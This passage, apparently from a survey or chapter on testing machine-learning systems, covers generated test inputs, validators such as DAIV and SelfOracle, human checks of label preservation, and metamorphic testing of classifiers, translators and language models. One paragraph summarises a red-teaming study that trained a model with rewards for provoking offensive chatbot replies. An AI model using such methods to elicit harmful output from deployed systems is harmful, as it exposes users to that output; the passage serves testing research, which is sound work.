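A language model then checked whether each altered input still had the same correct answer and whether the tested model's reply was wrong. In the main experiment, it confirmed 81.7 percent of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8 percent, it found that the correct answer had changed. People who checked samples of the confirmed failures agreed with about nine in ten. With the same number of calls to the tested model, VLTest's picture changes found about twice as many confirmed failures as an adapted version of SINVAD. Its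 text changes found 2.3 to 2.5 times as many as TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

The 121,235 confirmed failures came from 100 seeds for each of six combinations of task and model, or about 200 failures per seed, so they represent far fewer than 121,235 separate weaknesses.

### Synthetic faces with human judgements of identity

Zhu and colleagues' face experiment relied on the recognisers themselves to show that an altered face was still the same person, and it included no pairs of different people. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) avoided both problems in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They used a face generator to make 10,200 synthetic faces, changing one attribute at a time, such as pose or lighting. They then combined the faces into 48,000 pairs and collected 555,000 human annotations of the attributes of individual faces and of whether two pictures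 seemed to show the same person.

Human judgements of identity served as the test oracle. A recogniser counted as wrong if it matched two faces that people considered different, or separated two that people considered the same. Liang and colleagues tested three research models and found lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces.

In an ordinary collection of photographs, a gap like this might arise because one group's pictures are darker or show more turned heads. Controlling the attributes makes that explanation less likely. The method can also measure how much changing one attribute, such as pose, affects a recogniser's estimate of the distance between two faces.

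A synthetic person has no true identity, so two generated pictures show "the same person" only if people judge that they do. People are generally worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they rarely meet, so the choice of annotators could affect the measured gap. A tester of a passport gate would still want some pairs of real photos whose identities are known from documents.

### Test sentences written by language models

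A language model can rewrite an existing sentence or write a new one from instructions. Rewriting gives more natural variety than swapping synonyms, but it can still change the correct answer. Before filtering, 78.8 percent of VLTest's rewritten texts kept the same correct answer, compared with 86.5 percent of its altered pictures. Statements about pairs of pictures were especially difficult to rewrite because they often depend on a number or a word like "all", and changing it can make a true statement false.

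When a language model writes test inputs from instructions, the instructions can supply the labels. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had language models write test questions this way, such as statements that a person with a particular trait would agree with. Crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100 percent of the labels.

A bigger problem is that the generated inputs can lack diversity. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 3.7 percent of the chatbot's replies as offensive. They then trained the question-writing model with rewards for provoking such replies. In the most aggressive version, the share rose to about 40 percent, but most of the questions contained the word "invisible". When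 a generator is rewarded only for causing failures, training does little to push it toward new kinds of failure once it can reliably cause one kind.

Ordinary language models repeat themselves too, and different models often produce the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Using several models to write test sentences may therefore add less variety than a tester expects.

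### Rewriting a scene before drawing it

Language models can also write prompts for an image generator. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first uses a captioning model to describe a photograph, for example "A yellow bird on a twig". A language model then identifies details that can change without affecting the label, suggests alternatives, and writes a new caption such as "A blue bird on a twig". Finally, a diffusion model generates the new image, following the outlines in the original photograph so that the bird stays in the same place.

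Baresi and colleagues made 125,000 ImageNet test pictures this way. ResNet18 misclassified 53 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of the original pictures. The 5 percent figure looks unusually low, since PyTorch's documentation lists an error rate of about 30 percent for its pretrained ResNet18 on ImageNet's validation pictures.

When people checked 300 randomly chosen new pictures, all but one had kept the label. When they checked 100 pictures that ResNet18 had misclassified, only 82.7 percent had. These results don't fit together well, because if 53 percent of all the pictures were misclassified and 17 percent of those had lost their label, about 28 of the 300 random pictures should have lost theirs. The survey used two types of question, which may explain part of the difference. A tester needs the figure for the misclassified pictures, because those become bug reports.

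Baresi and colleagues also tested a model that labels every pixel of a driving scene. It did much worse on pedestrians in the redrawn pictures, but some of the pedestrians it appeared to miss may have been lost in the redrawing. Of the 13 pictures on which the raters reached a consensus, only 11 still showed the pedestrians.

DILLEMA made five new versions of each photograph, but these pictures were less varied than their number suggests. All five versions caused an error for 33 percent of the photographs, and none did for 25 percent. If each version had independently had the average 47 percent chance of causing an error, these shares would have been about 2 and 4 percent. Baresi and colleagues also warn that the language model may favour certain alternatives, such as red vehicles.

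### Shared gaps and blind spots

The main objection to generative testing is that a generator can only imitate what it has learned. Suppose a company trains a face recogniser on photographs that include almost nobody over 80, then tests it with images from a VAE trained on the same photographs. The recogniser may do badly on old faces, but the VAE will rarely produce any. Thousands of successful tests would therefore give the company very little evidence of how well the recogniser works on older people. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their VAE learned from a small sample of realistic images and might represent the rest poorly.

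Generators can still find weaknesses within the range of their training data. Byun and colleagues aim to produce ordinary-looking pictures, similar to the training examples, that a well-trained classifier nevertheless gets wrong. Such failures matter because users are likely to encounter similar inputs. However, this approach doesn't help with the missing old faces.

A VAE can train on the same pictures as a classifier without learning all the same mistakes. In the experiment with mixed-up labels, the classifier learned from the wrong labels, but the VAE never saw any labels, so it could expose the problem. A conditional VAE trained on the same wrong labels might have learned the same confusion. It could then draw a 0 when given the label 1, and the test would count the classifier's matching mistake as correct.

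Testers can also use a generator trained on different data from the model under test. Stable Diffusion was trained on many images that a small training set lacks, so it could help find failures that a VAE trained on that set can't. But web images have their own gaps, and a large commercial model may have been trained on many of the same images.

In the VLTest study, Duan and colleagues applied the same idea to the models that check the inputs. Two of the tested models, PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL, use image encoders from the SigLIP family, so they chose OpenCLIP to filter the pictures. They also chose a judge from the Llama family, which included none of the tested models. These choices make the checkers less likely to share mistakes with the tested models, but *Artificial Hivemind* is a reason not to assume that models from different companies are independent.

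Generated pictures, like rendered heads, can have unnatural textures that cause failures. VLTest's decoded seeds help to separate the effect of these textures from that of the intended change, because the seed and the changed picture have both passed through the same decoder. Human checkers catch pictures that no longer match their labels, but they may not notice a texture that affects the classifier.

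None of these measures shows which kinds of input are missing altogether. To find out, the tester has to compare the generated pictures with a list of the people and conditions the system will have to handle, such as the one Zhu and colleagues recommend. If old faces are missing, a larger generator may be able to produce some from a text prompt. If it can't, the company will have to photograph older people.

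## Checking that a generated input is valid and keeps its answer

Maryam and colleagues needed 364 people to find that only a third of the apparent failures in their benchmark of image generators were valid pictures that had kept their label. They chose not to use automatic checks because these test only whether a picture resembles the training data, not whether its label has changed. But a fuzzer can make far more pictures or sentences than people can look at, so researchers keep trying to build validators, which are programs that accept or reject generated inputs. The inputs a validator should accept depend on which property the tester cares about.

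### Four separate properties

A valid input is one that a competent person can confidently answer, and it keeps its label if the answer is the same as the seed's. People often confuse these properties with two others. An input is realistic if it could pass for something from the real world, and it is close to the training data if it resembles the examples the model learned from. An input can have some of these properties without the rest:

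| Test input | Valid | Realistic | Close to training data | Keeps its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 5 with faint specks on a normally black background | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| House number redrawn in black and white, still a 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| House number 5 that has become a convincing 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a power line in a white-out | No | Yes | No | No clear answer |
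| Incoherent patchwork of ordinary textures | No | No | Yes, by some measures | No clear answer |

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) describe the white-out in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. They worked with SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for faults in photographs of power grids. To test the software for Canadian winters, the company added artificial snow to photographs from South Korea. In one picture the snow was so thick that even an expert couldn't have found a fault. The picture could be realistic, since real snowstorms can do this too, but it has no right answer. They rejected another picture as unrealistic because its snowflakes made no sense.

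Researchers use the word "valid" for different properties, so the percentages of valid inputs they report are hard to compare. Ghobari and colleagues define validity as a combination of recognisability and closeness to the training data. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) counts both recognisability and naturalness as validity. In work on altered sentences, "valid" sometimes means that the label is unchanged.

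A tester can call a wrong answer a failure only if the input is valid and its expected answer is correct. Realism affects how much the failure matters, since users may never send an unnatural sentence. Closeness to the training data is the least important of these four properties, and a tester may deliberately choose inputs that lack it. But it is the easiest for a program to measure, so the early validators measured it.

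### Validators based on autoencoders

Two well-known validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a VAE, which encodes a picture and then redraws it. A VAE trained on digits becomes good at redrawing digits and usually does worse on other things. Both validators work in three steps:

1. Train a VAE on the same data as the model under test.
2. Have it redraw each generated picture, and measure how well the result matches.
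3. Reject the picture if the match is worse than some threshold.

They differ mainly in how they set the threshold. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced DAIV, which needs a second collection of pictures that are clearly invalid. For digits, this can be a collection of pictures of clothes. DAIV tries many thresholds on the two collections and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

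F = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of accepted pictures that are valid and R is the share of valid pictures that it accepts. Suppose a threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 digits and 30 of 1,000 pictures of clothes. Then P is 950/980, or 0.97, R is 0.95, and F is 0.96.

SelfOracle, which came from research on self-driving cars, needs no invalid pictures. It fits a gamma distribution to the VAE's errors on the training data. The tester then chooses how large a share of ordinary pictures SelfOracle may wrongly reject. At 0.01 percent, it would reject about 6 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits.

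Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to the output of three earlier test generators and found that 42 percent of the tests were invalid on average. Invalid tests also made the testing look more thorough than it was. On a digit classifier with 52 units, 100 valid tests activated 36 units, and adding 100 invalid tests raised the count to 42. However, DAIV classifies a test as invalid only because its VAE redrew the picture badly, so the accuracy of the 42 percent figure depends on how well DAIV agrees with people about which tests are invalid.

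### Comparing the validators with people

Riccio and Tonella measured this agreement. They used five generators:

- DeepXplore, which changes the brightness of a picture or adds patches to it
- DLFuzz, which adds faint noise
- SINVAD, which searches a generative model's latent space
- Feature Perturbations, which alters values inside a generative model's early layers
- DeepJanus, which redraws digits from pen strokes

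Riccio and Tonella collected 100 apparent failures on MNIST digits, 100 on photographs of house numbers, and 20 on ImageNet from each generator. They didn't use DeepJanus on ImageNet because the pictures were too complicated for it. Every picture was meant to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza, but the classifier had given another answer. They recruited 220 people online, and two people looked at each picture and either chose what it showed or said it didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella left out pictures on which the two disagreed about validity.

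The two validators accepted 84 percent of the pictures on average and agreed with people about 78 percent of them. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match. But people considered most of the pictures valid, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88 percent of the time, averaged in the same way. Adding up the counts for all the generators shows how little the validators helped:

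| | Accept everything | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid pictures accepted, of 819 | 819 | 603 | 712 |
| Invalid pictures rejected, of 95 | 0 | 40 | 29 |
| Valid share of accepted pictures | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.5% |

(Two of Riccio and Tonella's tables disagree about how many of DLFuzz's digits the validators accepted. These counts use the figures that favour the validators.)

DAIV rejected about a quarter of the valid pictures and raised the share of valid pictures among those left by two percentage points. SelfOracle rejected fewer valid pictures, but all 29 invalid pictures it caught were house numbers generated by DeepJanus, and it rejected 75 of the 76 pictures in that group.

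The validators made opposite mistakes on simple and complicated pictures. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so a VAE trained on them redraws even faint specks badly, though people hardly notice them. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 valid digits, and both validators rejected most of DeepXplore's valid ones. Both accepted all 18 of DeepXplore's invalid digits. Some of DeepXplore's brightness changes left a picture almost entirely white or black, and a nearly blank picture is probably easy to redraw. Dola and colleagues had checked three generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, so people would probably have accepted some of the tests in their 42 percent.

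On ImageNet, the validators accepted all 80 pictures, of which SINVAD's were the worst. The two assessors agreed on only 10 of SINVAD's 20 pictures, and said that 4 of those 10 showed no real object. Riccio and Tonella describe one as an incoherent patch of disparate elements. ImageNet is so varied that the VAE had learned to redraw almost any edge or texture. If each part of a picture looks like part of some photograph, the VAE can redraw the whole well even when the parts don't belong together. DAIV's examples of invalid pictures were photographs of celebrities, and the VAE redrew many of these well too, so no threshold separated them cleanly from ImageNet.

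### How many reported failures are real

Many pictures had changed their label, a larger problem that even a perfect validity check would have missed. For each generator's 100 reported failures, the table shows how many the assessors agreed were valid and how many of those still showed a 5.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: still a 5 | House numbers: valid | House numbers: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
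| DeepXplore | 75 | 69 | 52 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 98 | 70 | 35 |
| SINVAD | 96 | 56 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 | 50 | 61 | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 96 | 89 | 46 | 4 |

Over all five generators, only 38 percent of the valid house numbers kept their label. SINVAD's result is especially misleading if the tester looks only at validity. The assessors agreed on 74 of its house numbers and considered 67 of these valid, which is 90 percent. Only 6 of the 67, or 9 percent, were still a 5. The share of reported failures that were real is therefore

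share valid × share of valid inputs that keep their label = 0.90 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 in 100. The 26 pictures on which the assessors disagreed make this uncertain. If none of them was a real failure, the figure is 6 in 100, and if all of them were, it is 32. Both validators accepted all 100 pictures, because a 5 that has turned into a convincing 1 is still a perfectly good house number.

A changed label doesn't prove that the classifier was right. If a 5 has become a 1 and the classifier answers "7", it is still wrong, but its mistake isn't the one reported. The calculation counts only failures that were reported correctly.

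### False alarms from altered sentences

Sentences have the same problem. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) used four methods of replacing words to make 8,000 test cases from five collections of text. The tasks were to decide whether a review is favourable, whether one statement follows from another, and whether two questions mean the same thing. The models appeared to fail on 3,262 of the cases. Huang and colleagues took 100 of these apparent failures from each collection and had three people judge each one.

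They found that 44 percent were false alarms, in which the correct answer had changed. In addition, 71 percent had changed in meaning, 57 percent were unnatural, and 15 percent had neither fault. If 15 percent had neither, 85 percent had at least one, so

both faults = 71 + 57 - 85 = 43 percent

and 28 percent had only changed in meaning, while 14 percent were only unnatural.

A change in meaning doesn't always change the answer, as in the restaurant review whose waiter became late instead of rude. At least 27 percent of the cases (71 minus 44) changed in meaning but kept their label.

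Huang and colleagues write that only 1,435 of the 8,000 cases revealed real errors. This must be a slip, because 1,435 is 44 percent of the 3,262 reported failures, which is the share that were false alarms. The number of real errors would be about 1,827. With 500 cases checked, the usual margin of error is about 140 either way, and perhaps more because each collection contributed 100 cases regardless of how many failures it had. The number of false alarms may also be slightly too high, because deciding whether one statement follows from another has three possible answers, and a model can still be wrong after the correct answer changes.

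Their tool, also called AEON, gives each altered text two scores. To measure whether the meaning has changed, it turns the words into lists of numbers that depend on their context, and compares the original and altered texts:

similarity = 0.1 × lowest patch + 0.2 × average patch + 0.7 × whole text

AEON measures similarity using patches, each made up of a changed word and its neighbours, because the many unchanged words in a sentence would otherwise hide the effect of a single edit. To measure naturalness, it hides each word in turn and has a masked language model estimate how likely that word is in the gap. The naturalness score combines the lowest and the average of these probabilities. When one method replaced "powerful" with "terrible" in a sentence about a film, the new sentence was natural enough to pass, but its similarity was 0.58, below the threshold of 0.87 for reviews.

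Keeping only the texts that passed both checks reduced the share of false alarms from 44 to 26 percent. Huang and colleagues don't report how many real errors the filter removed. They also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same 500 cases, so the filter may do somewhat worse on new text.

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 short texts, including reviews altered with nine word-replacement methods to make a model fail. Readers gave 28.1 percent of the altered reviews a different label from the original.

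Readers also disagreed with the official label of 11.2 percent of the unaltered reviews, so not all of the 28.1 percent are due to the edits. Suppose readers misjudge altered reviews as often as unaltered ones, and let f be the share whose correct label really changed. The share of altered reviews that readers labelled as expected is then

0.719 = 0.888 × (1 - f) + 0.112 × f

which gives f ≈ 0.22. The real share may be lower, because readers found the altered reviews less clear and probably misjudged them more often.

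The methods differed greatly:

| Method | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack all use masked language models, whose replacements can change a sentence's meaning. Readers were less suspicious of sentences from BAE and CLARE than of those from most other methods, but gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. A tester who chose a method by how natural its sentences sound could easily pick one of the worst at preserving labels. BAE and PSO were two of the four methods that Huang and colleagues tested, which helps to explain why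 they found more false alarms.

Grammar checkers can't replace readers either. The checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7 percent of the altered reviews, while readers who saw both versions said that 40.6 percent contained new errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues may also have reversed one of their results on grammar. They report that readers were less suspicious of reviews in which they noticed bad grammar, but the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so the researchers may have counted a "yes" as an error. If so, readers suspected a computer's involvement more often when the grammar was bad (73 percent of reviews) than when it was good (45 percent), which makes more sense.

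### Validators that learn from people or use language models

Newer validators are meant to measure what people see in a picture. Ghobari and colleagues' tool, HiL-TV, compares each altered picture with its original using 13 measures, such as the difference in texture, and passes the results to a small classifier trained on people's judgements. When the classifier's confidence is low, a person judges the picture and the tool retrains the classifier with the answer. On average, HiL-TV judged 97 percent of the pictures correctly. Two methods that each used a single measure, one of them a VAE's reconstruction error, did clearly worse with the same amount of human work.

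In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validator on the human judgements that Riccio and Tonella had collected. They started from existing image classifiers, which already recognise many objects, so they needed fewer labelled examples. Invalid examples were still scarce, so they made more by slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring the ones they had. The validator agreed with people more often than six others, including ones based on VAEs and language models, and was up to 14 percent more accurate than the best of them. It also worked on pictures from generators it hadn't seen in training.

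DeepNaqqal needs labelled examples for each task, whereas a language model that accepts images can work from a written definition of validity. It can also check the label. In the VLTest study, Duan and colleagues gave the checking model the seed, its known answer and the altered input, and asked whether the answer still held. Checking an answer this way should be easier than answering the question from scratch. They didn't give it the tested model's reply, so the reply couldn't influence its decision.

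The checking model judged that the correct answer had changed in 14.8 percent of the apparent failures. It judged the input invalid or couldn't decide in only 2.1 percent. When people checked samples of its rejections, they agreed with 85 to 95 percent, depending on the reason for rejection. Duan and colleagues also found that checking each change separately isn't enough, because in 8.3 percent of the apparent failures with both a new picture and new wording, the two changes together altered the answer but neither did alone.

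Models can also judge realism. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models on telling photographs of real people from portraits made by two image generators. Each model first received four practice images with the correct answers. Using different practice images changed about a quarter of the verdicts on individual portraits, so a filter based on such a model could accept quite a different set of faces depending on its examples. A recognisably artificial face may still be a good test of a face recogniser.

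### What filters throw away

Every filter also rejects some good inputs. Before VLTest's main check, a cheaper program keeps a rewritten text only if it judges that the old text implies the new one and the new one implies the old. Duan and colleagues' figures give these results for 1,000 rewritten texts:

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 659 | 49 |
| Rejected | 129 | 163 |

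The filter removes 77 percent of the bad texts and 16 percent of the good ones. This trade-off is worthwhile because VLTest can easily make new variants, while calls to the tested model are limited. In a trial on three combinations of task and model, using all the filters raised the number of confirmed failures per 1,000 calls from 109 to 146, counting only failures that needed both a new picture and new wording.

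Rejecting valid inputs does more harm when those inputs have something in common. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's valid digits because of their specks, and at least 58 of them were still 5s. These were real failures, and a tester who relied on DAIV would have missed much of the evidence that faint noise confuses the classifier. A validator trained only on clear Korean photographs would probably reject many good pictures of snow, even though the test was meant to cover snow. A VAE trained on a company's photographs of mostly younger people may reject old faces and so hide a weakness of the recogniser.

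Limiting the generator has a similar drawback. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) restricts how far the latent vectors can stray, which makes unusual pictures less likely. In a small trial on handwritten digits, this raised the share of tests that people considered valid from 44 percent (11 of 25) to 80 percent. But restricting the vectors too much risks making all the pictures alike. A version that adjusted the restriction as it went needed 161 seeds to find 15 valid tests, or about 11 seeds per test, compared with 42 without any restriction.

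A tester can estimate how many real failures a filter discards by having people check a random sample of the rejected inputs, not only the accepted ones. If a filter rejects 5,000 apparent failures and people judge 10 of 100 sampled ones to be real, it has probably discarded about 500 real failures. If most of the 10 show snow or old faces, the tester should send such pictures to people instead of letting the filter decide.

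## Checking outputs through relations between related inputs

If adding glasses to a photograph doesn't change who is in it, a face recogniser should return the same name for both pictures. A tester can check this without knowing the correct name, so the test needs no labels. Metamorphic testing uses rules like this one as test oracles. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), the method dates from a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, and organisations such as Google, Meta and NASA have used it.

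### Input relations and output relations

A metamorphic relation has two parts. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

R_i(x1, ..., xn) ⇒ R_o(f(x1), ..., f(xn)), with n ≥ 2

where f is the system under test. If the inputs satisfy the input relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the output relation R_o. A test reports a violation when R_i is true and R_o is false. Usually n is 2, with a seed as x1 and an altered version of it as x2.

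Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the sine function:

x + y = π ⇒ sin x = sin y

Suppose a program calculates sines with the formula x - x³/6 + x⁵/120, which is accurate only for small x. For x = 1 it returns 0.8417, and for y = π - 1 it returns 0.8800. The results should be equal because sin(x) = sin(π - x), so the tester can tell that the program has a fault without a table of sines. The tester can make such a pair from any x by subtracting it from π.

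A correct program must satisfy the relation, but so do some faulty ones. A program that always returns 0 would pass, and so would one that returns twice the correct sine. A second relation catches both:

x + y = π/2 ⇒ sin² x + sin² y = 1

The first program gives 0 instead of 1, and the second gives 4.

For faces, Zhu and colleagues' relation is

FaceOf(x) = FaceOf(AddGlasses(x))

If the recogniser returns "Anna" for the original image and "Maria" for the version with glasses, at least one answer is wrong. This assumes that the image editor added the glasses and changed nothing else, and image editing is less reliable than subtraction as a way to produce a related input.

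To test a review classifier, a tester might reword "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" as "Our waiter was impolite, and the soup had gone cold". The input relation is that the two sentences mean the same thing, and the output relation is that the classifier gives them the same label. No program can check with certainty that two sentences mean the same thing, so a violation is only evidence of a fault in the classifier, whereas it proves a fault in the sine program.

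### Relations that require a change

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. The most common requirement is that the output stay the same, but there are others:

- **A stronger answer.** Replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make a positive review's score more positive.
- **The opposite answer.** If a model says that Mary is Tom's parent, it should say "child" when the tester swaps the two names in the question.
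- **A combined answer.** The names a model finds in two joined texts should be the names it finds in each text separately.
- **Anything except one answer.** If A implies B and B implies C, a model must not say that A contradicts C.

Relations that require the output to change catch some faulty systems that other relations miss. A classifier that labels every review "unfavourable" passes every test that paraphrases a review and requires the same label, but it fails when the tester reverses a review's meaning and requires a different one. Such relations are harder to apply correctly. Inserting "not" before "cold" in the soup review leaves the complaint about the rude waiter, so the correct label may not change.

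The right relation also depends on the form of the output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. If the system returns a score out of ten instead, the score should probably rise.

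### Translations with the same structure

The method suits machine translation because a sentence has many correct translations and checking one takes a bilingual person. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) credits Pesu and colleagues with the first such test that needed neither a reference translation nor human help. Another early method changed a name in a simple sentence like "Tom likes Nike" and checked whether more than one word of the translation changed.

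He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, extended this idea to ordinary news sentences. They assumed that changing one word of a sentence should rarely change the grammatical structure of its translation. Their method has four steps:

1. Hide one noun or adjective and have BERT, a masked language model, suggest replacements of the same part of speech. Repeat this for the other nouns and adjectives.
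2. Translate the original and all the variants.
3. Run a parser on each translation to find the grammatical links between its words, such as subject and verb.
4. Count each type of link, and add up the differences between the original's counts and each variant's. If the largest total exceeds a threshold, report that variant together with the original.

In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and did the same when "smart" was replaced with "cute". But when the word was "tall", the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall".

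He and colleagues applied the method to 200 sentences from CNN articles. It flagged 92 of them for Google Translate, and 64 of these (69.5 percent) contained a translation error. For Microsoft's Bing translator, 70 of 100 reports contained an error. Raising the threshold increased this share to 86 percent for Bing but produced fewer reports.

These percentages are somewhat generous because He and colleagues counted a report as correct if either translation contained an error, whether or not the error had caused the difference in structure. A cruder version, which only measured how many characters differed between the translations, was right 55 percent of the time for Google and 59 percent for Bing, so the parser added 11 to 15 percentage points.

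Some false alarms came from strange variants, like "on the fact" in place of "on the way". Others came from parser mistakes or from correct translations with different structures, such as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

The method can also miss serious errors. Pinjia He and colleagues describe a father who used Google Translate to read a Swiss zoo's ticket rules. The translation said that children up to 15 got in free, but left out that this applied only on their birthday. If the translator also omitted the birthday condition from every variant of the sentence, the translations would all have the same structure and the test would pass.

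### Testing language models with 36 relations

Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of their 191 relations in a tool called LLMorph. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related. They used ordinary code to make simple changes to the inputs, such as typing errors, and Hermes 2 to make harder ones, such as paraphrases. They ran about 560,000 tests, each with at least two inputs.

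On average, 18 percent of the tests ended in a violation. The rate was 14 percent for GPT-4, 18 percent for Llama 3 and 21 percent for Hermes 2. It varied much more between relations:

| Change to the input | Required output | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same input again) | Same | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Unrelated sentence added at the end | Same | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
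| Typing errors | Same | 21% |
| Exclamation marks instead of full stops | Stronger sentiment | 13% |
| Nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger sentiment | 21% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |
| Two names swapped in a one-way relation such as "parent" | Opposite | 80% |

Cho and colleagues inspected a sample of the violations by hand and found that 62 percent were real failures and 38 percent were false alarms. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. Its introduction also reports a "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60 percent, although FP normally stands for false positive. The detailed results show that the figure refers to true positives, and Terragni, one of the three authors, repeats the 62 percent in the 2026 article. The share of false alarms is similar to the 44 percent that Huang and colleagues found for sentences altered by replacing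 words.

Cho and colleagues picked three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with few violations counted as much as one with thousands. The 62 percent therefore doesn't apply directly to all the violations. If it did, about 11 percent of all tests would have exposed a real failure and 7 percent would have raised a false alarm.

The 80 percent rate for swapped names needs particular caution. Cho and colleagues list this relation among the most useful, with many violations and few false alarms. But elsewhere they suggest that its unusual results probably come from questions with several correct answers, because their comparison program can count a different correct answer as a failure.

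A violation also doesn't show which answer is wrong. In an example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4o read that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and was then asked which geological features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", but when the tool added extra spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct because, they say, cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. But glaciers do carve out cirques, so "cirque" is true, and it is wrong here only because the instructions restricted the model to the passage, which doesn't mention this. The test detected the inconsistency, but a person had to work out what the mistake was.

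The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so their violation rates are a poor guide to current models. The problems with the method itself are more likely to remain.

### Errors that both answers share

A system that makes the same mistake twice passes any test that requires equal answers. Suppose a classifier has two possible labels, and let e1 be its error rate on the seeds, e2 its error rate on the altered inputs, and b the share of pairs on which it gets both wrong. If the altered inputs keep their labels, the two answers differ exactly when one of them is wrong, so

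violation rate = e1 + e2 - 2b

If the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of the seeds and 10 percent of the altered inputs, and is wrong on both inputs in 8 percent of the pairs, only 4 percent of the pairs violate the relation. If the errors were independent, it would be wrong on both inputs in 1 percent of the pairs, and the violation rate would be 18 percent. The violation rate therefore can't be used as a measure of the error rate. It can fall when a system gets worse, if the new errors are consistent within each pair.

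Cho and colleagues took their inputs from labelled collections, so they could count the errors that the relations missed. In about 27 percent of the tests, the answer to the seed was wrong but the outputs satisfied the relation. In another 10 percent, the answer was wrong and the outputs violated the relation. The relations therefore missed about 73 percent of the wrong answers to seeds. Some answers counted as wrong may have been right, because the labels for the task of naming relations list only one of several possible answers. But the relations missed even more, about 79 percent, in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers.

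In a further 11 percent of the tests, the answer to the seed was correct but the outputs violated the relation. Cho and colleagues present these as faults that testing with labels overlooks, but some must be false alarms, and a tester with labels could find many of the others. If a change preserves the label, the tester can check the answers to both the seed and the altered input against it. This finds every failure that comparing the two answers would find, as well as cases where both answers are wrong in the same way. Relations that require the same answer are therefore mainly useful for seeds without labels.

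### Correct systems that fail

A correct system violates a relation when the relation doesn't hold for the particular input, and the test then raises a false alarm. In Cho and colleagues' study, the most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. In one case, a program meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. A model that answers the original question but says it doesn't understand the altered one has arguably done nothing wrong.

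Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give a subtler example. The premise "My car has four wheels" implies "I own a car". If "car" is replaced with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. The tested model correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown". A test based on synonyms would have reported this change as a failure.

Zhou and colleagues derive their relations from the laws of logic. Each test gives a model some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Their tool translates a formula for the premises into an equivalent one, and a language model writes the new formula in English, so that "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Other relations reorder the premises, rename everything consistently, or add a falsehood to the conclusion with "or", as in "or five times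 five equals one".

Zhou and colleagues ran 3,091 of these tests on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found that newer models still give inconsistent answers. Inconsistencies were especially likely when a test renamed things or rewrote the conclusion, and showing the models worked examples with step-by-step reasoning only partly helped. The correct answer should not change in these tests, but the laws of logic guarantee this only for the formulas, and the language model can make a mistake when it writes the English version. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of the reported failures and found that few were false.

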